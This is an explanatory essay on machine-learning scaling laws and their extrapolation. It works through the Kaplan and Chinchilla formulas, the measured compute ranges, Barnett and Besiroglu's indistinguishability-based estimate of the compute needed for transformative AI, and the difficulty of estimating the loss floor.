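# Extrapolating machine-learning scaling laws far beyond the measured range

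## What scaling laws measure and how far the measurements reach

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that relates a machine-learning model's prediction error to the scale of its training. Scale can mean the size of the model, the amount of data, or the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers use these formulas to plan large runs from small ones because they can typically afford to train the largest models only once (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*).

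Some forecasters use the same formulas to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Part of their estimate comes from extending a fitted curve many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the largest run in the fit. How much trust this extrapolation deserves depends first on what the curve describes and where the data stop.

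### Compute, tokens, parameters and loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averaged 1.4 tokens per word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, that token's surprise is −ln p, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average surprise per token over a large sample of text, and lower is better.

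A model that assigned equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan's vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 15 would have a loss of 2.7 nats, and a probability of about 1 in 5.5 would correspond to 1.7 nats. Loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so losses from different projects aren't directly comparable.

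Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training sets them; N stands for how many there are. D stands for the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, counts the individual arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, a simple rule connects the three quantities. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

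C ≈ 6ND

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for this training run, close to the 5.76 × 10²³ they had budgeted.

Researchers plot loss against scale with both axes logarithmic, so that equal distances along an axis represent multiplication by the same factor. This lets runs that differ in compute by a factor of a million fit on one chart. It also turns a power law, L = k·C^(−a), into a straight line with slope −a, because log L = log k − a·log C. Researchers can then extrapolate by extending the line with a ruler, which is much of the method's appeal.

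### Three functional forms

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted a pure power law to each kind of scale separately, in every case with the other kinds plentiful enough not to hold the model back:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase in optimally allocated compute multiplies it by 0.89. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c only set the height of each line, and Kaplan and colleagues attached no fundamental meaning to them. C_c is 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, or about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The formula predicts a loss of exactly 1 nat at that compute, and the predicted loss approaches zero as compute increases further.

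Real text can't be predicted perfectly, so the loss can't reach zero, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends must level off. They expected this to happen before the loss predicted by their compute law fell below what their data law allows for the amount of text an efficient run would use. They estimated that point at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI training, estimates GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the frontier has already passed the point by which Kaplan and colleagues expected the pure power law to fail.

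The power law with a floor repairs the obvious defect by adding a constant:

L(C) = E + K·C^(−a)

E is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches but never passes. Only the excess loss, L − E, shrinks with scale.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, used a floor and gave model size and data a term each. This is the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E should correspond to the entropy of the text, its inherent unpredictability. The term in N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term in D is the loss added by finite training. Fitting the formula to the measured losses sets all five of its constants together.

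### The compute-optimal exponent

A forecast usually starts from a compute budget C, without a particular model size N or amount of data D in mind. To turn the Chinchilla law into a curve in C, forecasters find the compute-optimal split, which is the combination of N and D with the lowest loss for a given budget.

Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves N as the only free choice, and the quantity to minimize is

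A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A bigger model shrinks the left-hand term and, by leaving fewer tokens for training, enlarges the right-hand one. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the balance point:

α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

Solving for N and D then gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Put this N back into A·N^(−α) and it falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Put this D back into B·D^(−β) and the exponent comes out the same. Along the optimal path, therefore, the whole law collapses into a power law with a floor:

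L(C) = E + K·C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The compute exponent is always smaller than either α or β, because the compute budget has to cover increases in both model size and training data. If α and β were equal, it would be half of each. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), gives the original fit's values more precisely, as α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. With these values the compute exponent is 0.155, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the excess loss.

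Kaplan's 0.050 is the slope of the entire loss, while this 0.155 is the slope of the excess alone, so the difference between them doesn't show that the later work found much faster progress. The two teams did disagree about the best split, with N growing as C^0.73 for Kaplan and as roughly C^0.5 for Hoffmann. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces this disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and to the small models it used.

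### A straight line and a curve that resembles one

The two shapes can look alike. In an invented example, both laws start at a loss of 2.70 nats. One is a pure power law with Kaplan's exponent, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the whole loss by 0.89. The other has a floor of 1.70 and an exponent of 0.155, so each tenfold increase multiplies only the loss above the floor (initially 1.00) by 0.70.

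| Compute, relative to the start | Loss, pure power law | Loss, power law with floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 2.14 | 2.19 |
| 10⁴ | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| 10⁶ | 1.35 | 1.82 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.85 | 1.73 |

After one order of magnitude, the laws differ by less than 0.01 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed moves a run's loss by about 0.02 nats, so an experiment covering only that range could not distinguish the laws. After ten orders of magnitude, one law predicts half the loss that the other does.

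On log-log axes, the pure power law keeps a slope of 0.050. The law with a floor has an average slope of 0.051 over the first factor of ten and 0.022 over the fourth. Its slope equals the exponent times the share of the loss above the floor, and the line flattens as that share shrinks. Subtracting the floor of 1.70 from every loss would give a straight line with slope 0.155, but no training run measures the floor directly.

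### The forms in use now

Nobody would plan a frontier run from the constants in the 2020 and 2022 papers, but researchers still use their formulas. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call the additive law with a floor "arguably the most popular" choice for fitting. This law is the power law with a floor when applied to a single measure of scale, and the Chinchilla law when applied to N and D together.

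Kaplan's team also had a formula for N and D together, which survives too:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

This form puts the terms for limited model size and limited data inside one bracket, so the effect of adding data depends on the size of the model. It sets no floor on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) still includes it among the three laws in N and D that it compares.

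Several groups now combine the two traditions by keeping the floor and raising the Chinchilla terms to a further power, γ:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

The split that minimizes the bracket is the same as before, so the compute-optimal exponent becomes γ·αβ/(α+β). *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested a law of this family against the Chinchilla law on several sets of runs. On the runs farthest from those used for fitting, the new law cut the prediction error about sevenfold in one comparison but only from 2.46 to 2.32 in another. In both comparisons, the Chinchilla law explained more than 99% of the variation in loss among the runs used for fitting, which is a reason not to treat a good fit as strong evidence that a law will extrapolate well.

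### Distances inside and outside the fits

The measured range of a scaling law can differ by variable, though reports often say that the trend holds over "six to eight orders of magnitude". Kaplan and colleagues claim eight orders for compute, six for parameters and a little over two for data. Their models ran from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, a ratio of two million, which matches the claim of six orders. Their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which is three orders, but the fit was poor for the smallest datasets.

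Kaplan and colleagues' standard training run was 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each. For their largest model that comes to around 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is the top of the compute range. Eight orders of magnitude below that is about 10¹³ FLOP. The compute fit covers only roughly six of those eight orders, because it excludes single-layer networks, and the change from one layer to two appears as a lump in the data near 10¹⁵ FLOP.

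The Chinchilla grid covers a much narrower range of compute, at higher values. Its models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Its nine fixed compute budgets ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a span of 2.7 orders of magnitude. The Chinchilla model used about 190 times the highest of these budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues also tabulated optimal model sizes up to 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude above the highest budget, but acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about extrapolating that far.

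Newer public suites reach higher, but not by much. Krajewski and colleagues published one in 2025, which Mlodozeniec and Frei reanalyze. Its models have 17 million to 17 billion parameters and were trained on 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so a thousandfold range in parameters becomes a millionfold range in compute. At ten tokens per parameter, the range would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²² FLOP, and longer runs of the biggest models would extend it somewhat.

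Delphi, an open suite of models that the Marin project released in 2026, spans 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes the runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP as held out, meaning that the team excluded them from the fit to test the scaling law's predictions. The largest run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. It used 300 times as much compute as the top of the fitted range, which therefore ends near 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

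The table compares these ranges with the 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP at which forecasters have placed transformative AI. Its last two columns give the extrapolation distance, in orders of magnitude, from the top of each range to 10³⁰ and to 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The next section explains where these two figures come from.

| Runs | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders covered | Orders to 10³⁰ | Orders to 10⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
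| Kaplan and colleagues | about 10¹³ to 10²¹ | 8 (about 6 in the fit) | 9 | 19 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ | 2.7 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| Krajewski suite, at 10 tokens per parameter | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²² | 6 | 7.8 | 17.8 |
| Delphi, runs in the fit | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ | 2 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| Delphi, with held-out runs | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ | 4.5 | 7 | 17 |
| Largest published compute estimates | about 5 × 10²⁶ | single runs | 3.3 | 13.3 |

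The last row is an outside estimate of how much compute a company spent, not a measured loss, so it adds no point to any public curve. It shows that models at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP exist and function. Checking whether their losses match the predictions of a formula fitted at 10²¹ FLOP would require the losses, the text they were measured on and the details of the training runs.

For curves that people outside a company can inspect, the near end of the interval is about seven orders of magnitude past the highest point in the table, and the far end is seventeen past it. The nearer distance alone is more than the full range that most of these suites cover.

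Training data has to grow along with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that an optimal run at 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 216 trillion tokens. If data keeps growing as the square root of compute, a run at 10³⁰ FLOP needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, nearly four thousand times as many as the longest run in their grid, and a run at 10⁴⁰ FLOP needs about 2 × 10²⁰. Epoch AI estimates that text, images, video and audio will provide between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens for training by 2030. The requirement at 10³⁰ FLOP falls within that range, but the requirement at 10⁴⁰ is about ten thousand times the upper estimate.

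Epoch AI judges that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030, which would extend the measurements to within a factor of five of 10³⁰ FLOP. It also estimates that, on modern hardware, unavoidable delays in passing signals through a model limit training runs to somewhere between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. If that is roughly right, nobody could check the curve across at least eight of the ten orders of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOP without first redesigning the hardware or the training method.

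## How a loss curve becomes a compute estimate for transformative AI

A scaling law predicts loss from a compute budget. To use it in reverse and estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, a forecaster first has to decide what loss such an AI would have. Every finite model has a loss above the curve's lower limit, so matching human text perfectly would take infinite compute. The curve doesn't show the loss at which a model becomes as useful as a skilled person, so the forecaster has to estimate that some other way.

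Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, estimate the compute needed for transformative AI from how much of a model's writing a careful reader would have to see before telling it apart from human writing. (Autoregressive models, such as language models, produce a sequence one piece at a time.) Epoch AI, where both worked, calls this the Direct Approach, in contrast to forecasts that infer the compute requirement from comparisons with the human brain. With mid-range inputs, the method gives about 10³⁵ FLOP. The calculation has few steps, and a reader can check most of them with a calculator.

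### Excess loss as evidence

Write p for the probabilities with which human authors produce each next token, and q for the model's probabilities. The loss splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the surprise that would remain for a predictor that knew the true probabilities. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p/q) over human text, which is the extra surprise from using q in place of p.

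Barnett and Besiroglu follow Hoffmann and colleagues in taking the floor of the Chinchilla law to be H(p), which makes the whole excess loss a KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = L − E = A/N^α + B/D^β

KL divergence also measures how fast a judge who knows both p and q exactly would gather evidence about whether a human or the model wrote a text. By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds that a human wrote the text by p/q, so it adds ln(p/q) to the log odds. If a human did write it, the average addition is the KL divergence, so an excess loss of 0.24 nats gives the judge an average of 0.24 nats of evidence per token.

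As a simpler case, suppose human text were a string of fair coin tosses and the model produced heads 60% of the time. The divergence would be ½·ln(0.5/0.6) + ½·ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.020 nats per toss. If the model produced heads 55% of the time, the divergence would be 0.005 nats per toss, so halving the bias cuts the evidence in each toss to about a quarter.

### The reading time of an ideal judge

Barnett and Besiroglu use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald analysed in 1945, to find out when the judge becomes confident. The judge starts with even odds, or log odds of zero, and reads until one of the two hypotheses reaches a chosen probability γ. That happens when the log odds reach T or −T, where T = ln(γ/(1−γ)). For 90% confidence, T is ln 9, or about 2.20.

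Wald proved that the average log odds at the stopping point equal the average number of tokens read times the average evidence per token. A judge who stops right at the threshold and is correct with probability γ ends at T (in favour of the truth) in a fraction γ of cases and at −T in the rest, which averages (2γ − 1)·T. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the reading time:

k_ideal = (2γ − 1)·ln(γ/(1−γ)) / (L − E)

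Barnett and Besiroglu's general expression reduces to this one when the starting odds are even and the thresholds are symmetric. This requires correcting a misprint in their appendix, which has log γ where the threshold belongs.

At 90% confidence the numerator is 1.76, so the judge needs about 86 tosses to identify the 60% coin and about 350 for the 55% coin. The Chinchilla law gives an excess loss of 0.24 nats per token at the Chinchilla model's own compute, so there the judge needs only seven tokens, or about five words.

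Wald's argument treats tokens as independent draws, but the tokens in a text depend on one another. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore model language as a stationary ergodic process, one whose statistics don't change over time and can be estimated from any long enough sample. In such a process the average evidence per token approaches a fixed rate, so the formula still holds approximately for long texts. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called this a reasonable simplification but wondered whether it fits texts that contain new discoveries.

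Hoffmann and colleagues defined their loss for sequences up to a fixed maximum length. If a document's first and last pages don't fit in one sequence, a contradiction between them doesn't add to the loss, but a judge who has the whole document would spot it.

Sempere also doubted that the judge would stop right at the threshold. A model's output might be nearly perfect except for a rare and unmistakable slip, like the misshapen hands in some generated pictures, and that one slip would push the evidence far past the threshold. He didn't expect the resulting error to be large. To see how large it can be, suppose a model copies human text exactly, except that each token has a small probability δ of being an unmistakable slip. Its excess loss is about δ, so the formula predicts a reading time of 1.76/δ. On text from the model, an ideal judge would stop after 0.89/δ tokens on average, because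 a slip usually ends the test early. The formula's prediction is about twice the actual average, and on the Chinchilla curve, doubling the reading time takes nearly a hundred times as much compute.

Barnett and Besiroglu define their measure on samples from the model, but the loss is an average over human text. If p is the distribution of human text and q is the model's, the evidence per token in text the model wrote is KL(q‖p), not KL(p‖q), and the Chinchilla law doesn't describe KL(q‖p). The two divergences nearly agree when the distributions are close in every respect, but KL(q‖p) is infinite if the model even rarely writes something a human never would.

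### The slowdown factor

People don't know p or q, and they miss most of the evidence in a text. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge's log odds move more slowly than an ideal judge's by a constant factor s, the slowdown factor. The human reading time is then s times longer:

k = s·(2γ − 1)·ln(γ/(1−γ)) / (L − E)

They call k the model's k-performance: the number of tokens a judge must read to tell its output reliably from a human's.

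They also offer a second picture, in which the judge notices only a fraction 1/s of the evidence but weighs that fraction correctly. They treat the pictures as interchangeable because the average update is the same in both, but the judges would behave differently. With s = 53, a judge who updates slowly and reports 90% confidence has already read 53 × 2.2, or about 116, nats of evidence, and would almost never be wrong. Sempere objected that such a person could notice the slowness and correct for it, and he thought it more likely that people sometimes take evidence to point the wrong way. The second picture is the better foundation because a judge who overlooks most clues and weighs the rest properly has nothing to correct, and is right 90% of the time when reporting 90% confidence, as the formula requires.

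Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure s. Volunteers would press a key to reveal a text one word at a time, and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The experimenters would reward speed and calibration, and compare the volunteers' reading times with those of an ideal judge. The forecast instead took its values for s from a poll of Epoch staff, with a median near 53, a 15th percentile near 10 and an 85th near 290. Epoch AI calls s perhaps the most subjective of the parameters.

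The experiment would also test whether s stays constant from one model to the next, which matters a great deal to the forecast. A model that writes much more like a human than any existing one would presumably have subtler flaws, and people might overlook a larger share of them. In that case s would rise as models improve, and the compute needed for a given k would fall.

### From indistinguishable to competent

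The formula links compute to k. Barnett and Besiroglu link k to usefulness by assuming that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model were worse than a person at some task, its output would show the shortfall somewhere, and a good enough judge could use that to tell the two apart. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, relies on the same idea.

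In their chess example, a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to distinguish a program's play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games are shorter than that, so the program should play any one game about as well as a grandmaster, or better. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting*, a 2024 walk-through of the method, applies the same reasoning to science. If papers are under 100 pages and a judge would need 1,000 pages to identify the machine, then the machine writes papers as well as scientists do.

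Epoch AI chose scientific writing as the test task because it considers automating science a strong candidate for a transformative change. It puts the average paper at 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens. The k required for transformative AI is again a matter of judgement, and another staff poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The geometric midpoint is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four papers. Barnett and Besiroglu suspected that they were even more uncertain about k than about the scaling law.

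One weakness of the calculation is that its loss curve doesn't describe scientific writing. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on a mixture of about 45% web pages and 30% books, with smaller shares of news, code, Wikipedia and a second web collection. A model that could pass for the people who wrote that text would have shown their level of competence, which is some way from a research scientist's. Epoch AI acknowledges that the law comes from internet text. Encouragingly, Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar optimal split between parameters and data when they trained on web text alone and on code alone. But the split depends only on the ratio of α to β, so the compute exponent and the loss floor could still differ for other kinds of text.

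Copying people well enough to fool a judge is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player and still be easy to recognise as a program. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat their result as an upper bound on the compute requirement. Developers may find a way to achieve high-quality reasoning that takes less compute than imitation, and Convergence Analysis adds that AI might transform society by some path other than science.

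The bound is "soft" because it holds only for given values of the inputs. It also depends on the curve continuing. If the excess loss starts to fall more slowly, fooling the judge would take more compute than calculated, perhaps without limit. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, by comparing the upper bound it gives for human-level play with the compute that developers actually needed. They had not run this test when they published.

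### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues give the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the slowdown and k, this example takes the geometric midpoints of the ranges in Barnett and Besiroglu's report, s = 53.4 and k = 21,060 tokens, with the judge at 90% confidence. Rearranging the formula for k gives the excess loss that the model may have:

L − E = 53.4 × 1.76 / 21,060 ≈ 0.0045 nats

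Each token then carries slightly less evidence than one toss of the 55% coin.

The other half of the calculation is the excess loss as a function of compute. With these constants, the compute-optimal split of the Chinchilla law gives

L(C) − E = 814·(C/6)^(−0.1535)

At the Chinchilla model's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the excess is 0.24 nats. To bring it down to 0.0045, training has to shrink it 54-fold, and the compute must grow by a factor of 54^(1/0.1535), which is about 1.9 × 10¹¹. The result is

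C ≈ 1.1 × 10³⁵ FLOP

This estimate is eleven orders of magnitude above the compute used to train Chinchilla, and more than thirteen above the largest fixed compute budget in the fitting data. The law also implies a model with about 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters, trained on 4.6 × 10¹⁸ tokens, which is about 230 times the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of the tokens that will be available for training by 2030.

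The predicted loss is 1.6945 nats, which is 0.0045 above the fitted floor of 1.69. That gap is less than a quarter of the variation between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues estimated. If the true entropy of the text were 0.005 nats below the fitted floor, no amount of compute on this curve would be enough.

Repeating the calculation may give an answer that differs by about a factor of two, which is minor here. With the exponents taken to four digits, the answer is 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's page for its interactive model lists A as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues have 406.4. Using 306 gives 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

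### The price of a longer deception

The excess loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.1535), and k is inversely proportional to the excess loss, so k rises as C^0.1535. Multiplying k by ten therefore takes 10^(1/0.1535) times as much compute, which is about 6.5 orders of magnitude more. Barnett and Besiroglu describe the relationship between compute and k-performance as linear, but only their logarithms are linearly related.

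The table applies the formula to several lengths of text, with the slowdown at 53.4 and the confidence at 90%.

| Tokens before the judge is 90% sure | Excess loss allowed (nats) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 390 (the Chinchilla model) | 0.24 | 6 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 5,600 (one average paper) | 0.017 | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 21,060 (the worked example) | 0.0045 | 1 × 10³⁵ |
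| 100,000 (about 18 papers) | 0.0009 | 3 × 10³⁹ |

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest in published estimates, would have a k of about 1,100 tokens if it followed the Chinchilla recipe, meaning the architecture, data mixture and everything else that stays fixed as a model grows. The worked example requires text nineteen times as long, which takes another eight orders of magnitude of compute.

The same amplification applies to errors in the inputs. Assuming that one average paper is enough, rather than nearly four, lowers the estimate by 3.7 orders of magnitude. Requiring the judge to be 99% confident instead of 90% multiplies the reading time for any given model by 2.6, so a less accurate model reaches the same k, and the estimate drops to about 2 × 10³². The choice of 90% over 99% seems arbitrary.

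The interval from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP comes from this sensitivity. If the slowdown stays at its midpoint, raising k from Barnett and Besiroglu's 15th percentile (3,129 tokens) to their 85th (141,714 tokens) raises the compute requirement from 5 × 10²⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. If k stays at its midpoint instead, varying the slowdown between its own percentiles gives nearly the same range, from 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP for the least perceptive judges to 7 × 10³⁹ FLOP for the most perceptive.

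### The published distribution

Barnett and Besiroglu gave both inputs lognormal distributions, whose logarithms follow a bell curve, and plotted the resulting compute requirement on an axis from 10⁵ to 10⁶⁵ FLOP. The requirement depends only on the ratio of k to s, so its distribution can be reconstructed from the percentiles. It has a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP and a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude. Roughly 24% of the probability lies above 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and about 7% lies below 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of the largest training runs at the time. Those runs had not produced transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted the distribution.

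The middle 80% of the unadjusted distribution covers about 18 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised the best-known biological forecast, published by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, for covering more than 20, so their own estimate is not much more precise. Their better argument is that experiments can narrow the range. Measuring the slowdown factor exactly would cut it to about 13 orders of magnitude. The remaining uncertainty comes from k, the length of text a transformative AI must be able to write undetected, and it is less obvious what experiment would settle that.

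All of this width comes from the two judgemental inputs, with the curve treated as exact. Epoch AI's interactive model, which followed later in 2023, also let the curve's constants vary, with a standard deviation of 25 for A and B and 0.05 for α and β. This spread expresses doubt about the curve, but if the draws are independent, as the description suggests, many of the resulting curves contradict the training runs behind the law. For example, with both exponents one standard deviation low, the excess loss at the Chinchilla model's compute would be 0.92 nats instead of 0.24.

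### From compute to dates

Epoch AI turned the upper bound into a central estimate by moving the whole distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP, multiplying each distance from that point, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. This turns 10³⁵ into about 10³². Epoch AI justified the shift by saying that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if autoregressive deep learning remains the dominant approach. The 5/7 does not come from the derivation, so the shift of nearly three orders of magnitude rests on judgement. In the discussion under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, the essay's author gave a similar personal estimate, a distribution centred on about 10³² FLOP with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

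These figures are in effective FLOP, the compute that training would take with the algorithms of 2023. The interactive model multiplies the physical operations available in a given year by a factor for algorithmic progress, so developers could reach 10³² effective FLOP with far fewer physical operations. Limits on physical compute therefore don't directly rule out the larger figures. But a single multiplier implies that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. An improvement that changed the scaling law's exponent would save a much larger or smaller proportion at 10³² FLOP than it did in the experiments where it was found.

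The model's projection of compute supply starts from the largest training run of 2023, which cost an estimated $61 million. At about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that buys some 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model then projects spending, hardware and algorithms forward, capping the share of world output that can be spent on a single run. In the model, transformative AI arrives when effective compute exceeds the requirement. The final version gave a 57% probability of this happening by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median arrival year was 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. Epoch AI presented these figures as the output of an extrapolation and said that they weren't its authors' overall view.

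When Convergence Analysis changed the slowdown and k in the interactive model to other values it found plausible, the median moved later by as much as a few decades. Changes in the opposite direction had little effect, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, because the model accounts for the fact that runs of 10²⁵ FLOP hadn't been enough for transformative AI. Convergence Analysis also ran an older version of the code with the refitted constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*, which moved the dates earlier.

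## Estimating the floor of the curve

The worked example puts transformative AI 0.0045 nats above a floor of 1.69 nats. No training run gets close enough to the floor for researchers to measure it, so they have to estimate it. They can fit a curve to the runs they have and read off the constant, or try to measure how predictable the text is.

### The entropy of the next token

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) defines the floor as the entropy of the next token given its context, averaged over contexts. This entropy is close to zero after "the capital of France is" and large after "my favourite colour is", because even a predictor using the true probabilities would often assign a low probability to the colour that follows.

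For artificial text, the floor can be calculated. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on a graph, where each token is a node and the walk moves to a neighbouring node at random. One of their graphs has 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, so the average node has 13 neighbours. The walk picks among them with equal probability, which puts the lowest possible loss near ln 13, or 2.6 nats. For a predictor that counts the moves in D tokens of training data, they derive an expected loss of E + B/D plus smaller terms, where E is exactly the entropy of the walk. A floor fitted to such runs can therefore be checked against the calculated value.

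No such check is possible for English. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generative model behind it. Almost every long context occurs only once, and nobody can repeat the writing to measure how often a different word would have come next. For the same reason, the "human probabilities" p in Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation are an idealization. It is a reasonable one, but it means that no experiment could confirm a value for their floor.

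### What the fitted constant contains

The fitted value of E is whatever constant makes the formula best match the measured losses, so it includes the entropy of the text and any other loss that stays roughly the same across the runs.

Suppose someone fits a curve in model size to a group of models that were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the data term of the Chinchilla law is 0.25 nats for every model in the group. Because this term is the same for every model, the fit can't separate it from the entropy, and the curve levels off at 1.94 nats instead of 1.69. Barkeshli and colleagues write E_D for the constant at a fixed amount of data and E_N for the constant at a fixed model size. These should approach the entropy only in the limit of unlimited data and unlimited model size, respectively.

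The architecture can add to the constant too. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and a context of 100 tokens on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational quality. They enlarged the models only by widening them, and the Chinchilla formula fitted to these runs has a floor of 2.80 nats per token. On the same corpus, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a loss of 0.638 bits per byte for a much stronger model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, with up to 512 bytes of context. One bit is 0.693 nats, and a token averages about 4.7 bytes in their sample of recent web pages, so this loss is roughly 2.1 nats per token.

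Kimi-K2-Base's loss is therefore about 0.7 nats below the "irreducible" loss of the two-layer models. The comparison is rough because Kimi-K2-Base had somewhat more context for the typical token and may have seen some of the pages in training. But those differences would have to be very large to explain the gap. More likely, much of the 2.80 nats comes from the limits of two-layer transformers rather than the unpredictability of English. Barkeshli and colleagues also give a second floor for FineWeb-Edu, 3.18 nats, a rough proxy based on the lowest constant in their one-variable fits.

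The Chinchilla models were far deeper, so their floor should contain less of this. Nobody knows how much less.

### Reading the floor off the training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69 nats is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt, put it at about 1.82, and Barkeshli and colleagues got 1.817 when they fitted the same formula to the data that the replication had recovered. The refitted floor is 0.13 nats higher than the original, which is 28 times the 0.0045 nats between the original floor and the worked example's target loss of 1.6945. That target is below the refitted floor.

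Some researchers have left the floor out of their fits. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues fitted a pure power law in model size to the losses of six models from the open Pythia suite, each trained on 300 billion tokens of a mixed collection called the Pile. When Barkeshli and colleagues added a constant for the floor, the exponent nearly doubled and the mean squared error fell by almost a factor of ten. Leaving the constant out makes the exponent too small. Barkeshli and colleagues expect that the exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues published in 2020 is also too small, because it was fitted without a floor.

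A pure power-law fit treats the log-log slope of the total loss as the exponent, so if the floor makes up about half of the loss, the fitted exponent is about half its true value. The Pythia result is what one would expect in that case, although the constant in that fit also includes the loss due to finite data.

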